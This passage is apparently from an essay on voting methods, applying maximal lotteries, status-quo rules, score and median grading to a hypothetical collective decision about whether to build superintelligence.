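A majority winner gets a 100% chance, so Conditional wins the first example without any randomness. When three options beat each other in a circle, each option's chance is proportional to the lead between the other two. In the second example, Conditional leads Never by 36, Never leads Build by 30 and Build leads Conditional by 34, so the lottery gives Build 36%, Conditional 30% and Never 34%. Against Build, for instance, Conditional's deficit and Never's lead cancel out: 0.30 × (−34) + 0.34 × 30 = 0. Delay gets no chance because everyone prefers Conditional to it.

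Maximal lotteries have a strong theoretical justification. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, show that they are the only method to meet two conditions together:

- If two separate electorates would choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they vote together.
- Adding variants of one option doesn't change the chances of the others, and the variants share their chance as they would if voters were choosing only among them.

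No voting method meets both conditions without using chance, given a few basic requirements. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) extends the result from a model that records only shares of voters to electorates with a finite number of people. Under the second condition, supporters of a permanent ban on superintelligence couldn't raise its 34% chance by proposing ten versions of the ban, and opponents couldn't lower that chance by splitting the ban.

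The lottery is less secure against misreporting by blocs. In the first example, if all 28 Build supporters falsely rank Conditional last, the chances become 50% for Conditional, 43% for Delay and 7% for Never. They would prefer this result only if they preferred Delay to Conditional strongly enough to accept a small risk of a permanent ban.

Brandl and colleagues think a lottery suits a small group that often votes on where to meet, because luck evens out over time. For a high-stakes election such as the US presidency, they expect many people to consider a lottery "a failure of deliberative democracy". The objection is stronger for superintelligence, because the group may get to choose only once and be unable to undo its choice. A lottery's probabilities can also represent shares of a budget or of time, but superintelligence can't be built in part.

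People who fear Build should prefer the lottery, which gives it a 36% chance, to ranked pairs, which would choose it for certain. But the lottery is stable only until the draw. If Build comes up, 65 voters would rather have Never, and they know that a second draw would probably not pick Build. If Conditional or Never comes up, the losers have the same reason to demand another draw. With the same rankings and one draw a year, Build would have an 89% chance of coming up at least once in five years.

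A lottery limited to options that a later vote can reverse would be easier to defend. In the second example, that limit makes the lottery unnecessary, because Conditional beats both Delay and Never. But the 67 voters who prefer Build to Conditional could reasonably ask who decided to exclude Build.

### Giving the existing state of affairs a special place

In a yes-or-no vote on a proposal, people can always keep the status quo by voting no. Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, argue that voters should keep this right when there are more proposals, because otherwise whoever writes the list can veto the status quo. Their method first keeps only the options that a majority prefers to the status quo. If one of these beats all the others, it wins. Otherwise, the most cautious version of the method keeps the status quo.

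In the first example, this method always chooses Conditional, whatever the existing state is. In the second, the result depends on the starting point:

| Existing state | Options a majority prefers to it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Never | Never |
| Never | Conditional, Delay | Conditional |
| Conditional | Build | Build |
| Delay | Build, Conditional | Build |

Each vote gives a clear answer, but its result becomes the existing state for the next vote. A group that starts with Build moves to Never, then to Conditional, then back to Build. Shapiro and Talmon acknowledge that such a sequence may never settle. This one could end at Build if building is irreversible.

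People would also disagree about what the existing state is. A supporter of Never could say it is Never, because no superintelligence exists, while someone else could say it is Build, because companies are trying to build one. In the second example, treating Never as the existing state leads to Conditional, and treating Build as the existing state leads to a permanent ban. Supporters of Never would therefore do better to accept that the existing state is Build.

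The cautious version can even preserve an existing state that all 100 voters rank below each of the four options. Suppose that state is a secret arms race between governments, and the voters' other preferences match the second example. No option beats all the rest, so the arms race continues. Shapiro and Talmon also suggest choosing the option with the largest lead over the existing state, but here each option would beat the arms race 100 to 0, so all four would tie.

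Shapiro and Talmon defend comparisons with the existing state partly because these are easier to make than comparisons between two imaginary futures. If people misjudge each imaginary comparison 10% of the time, they get all three comparisons in a circle right only 73% of the time. This argument works well for deciding where to put a hospital, one of their examples. It is much weaker for superintelligence, because people disagree most about where the existing state of affairs is heading.

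### Scores and grades

Voters could also score each option, for example from 0 to 10, and the group could choose the one with the highest total. If people keep their scores when an option is removed, the other totals don't change, so score voting passes the list test. But people would probably change their scores. With only Build and Conditional left, many would give 10 to the one they prefer and 0 to the other, and the result would follow the majority again.

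In the second example, voters could change the winner by exaggerating their scores. With the scores given earlier, Conditional wins by 709 points to Build's 446. The 32 voters who want a permanent ban give Build 3 points and Conditional 2, so they hardly care which of the two wins. But if they raise Build to 10 and lower Conditional to 0, Build wins by 670 to 645. Their preference of one point out of ten would then decide whether to build superintelligence. The 33 voters who gave Build 0 can't respond, because they are already using the whole scale.

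People may also give top marks to their favourite and no points to the other options, because points for a second choice could help it beat their favourite. The think tank Sightline (2017) calls this "bullet voting". If everyone does it, score voting becomes plurality voting, and Build wins the second example.

The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki propose comparing each option's median grade instead. If five people give an option A, B, B, E and E, its grade is B. An extreme grade has no more effect than a moderate one on the same side of the median. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Balinski and Laraki proved that under the median and similar methods, voters have no reason to lie if they only want each option's final grade to be as close as possible to their own. But this guarantee does not hold when the grades decide a winner. In the second example, when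 the 32 exaggerate, Build's median rises from 3 to 10 while Conditional's stays at 9, so Build wins again.

### What each rule secures, and at what price

| Rule | What it secures | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality and two-round runoff | None of the three tests | Can miss a majority winner; similar options split the vote |
| Instant runoff | The list test for exact clones | Can miss a majority winner |
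| Borda count | None of the three tests | Can miss a majority winner; clones can change the result |
| Approval, scores and median grades | The list test, if voters don't adjust their marks | Can overrule a majority; rewards exaggeration |
| Ranked pairs and other pairwise rules | The majority test whenever an option can pass it, and then the list test for removing losers | In a circle, a majority still prefers another option |
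| A threshold above three quarters | An option that no majority of that size wants to replace | Often keeps the existing state |
| Maximal lottery | The majority test on average, until the draw; the list test for exact clones | May choose Build by chance |
| Special status quo | A change only to something a majority prefers | Repeated votes can go round in a circle |
| Drawing one ballot at random | The honesty test for individuals | Build could win with very little support |

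Brandl and colleagues note that drawing one ballot at random is the only rule that passes the honesty test for individuals and never picks an option when everybody prefers another. It would give Build a 35% chance in the second example, about the same as under the maximal lottery. It would also give Build a chance in the first example, which the maximal lottery would not.

No rule in the table that always finds a majority winner also passes the honesty test, and this conflict remains even when voters have limited information. Rules that always elect an option with a majority of first choices give some blocs an obvious manipulation, as the earlier example with 100 voters showed. Arribillaga and colleagues prove that with at least three voters and three options, the only possible exception is four voters choosing among three options, where the Borda count has no obvious manipulation.

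A pairwise rule seems the best choice for a vote on superintelligence. Majority cycles are probably rare in large electorates, so one option will most likely beat every other option head to head, and only a pairwise rule is sure to select it.

The group would also need to decide in advance what happens if there is a circle. Its members would find it hard to agree afterwards, because in the second example ranked pairs leads to Build, the Borda count to Conditional, and the status-quo method to Never if building is already under way. Each of these results is preferred by a majority to one of the others, so a vote on which rule to use would go in the same circle. If the group thinks a mistaken decision to build would be much worse than a mistaken wait, a higher threshold for Build alone is easier to justify than a lottery or a rule that picks the narrowest loser. In the second example, however,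 that threshold would mean that 67 of 100 people have to live under Conditional although they prefer Build.
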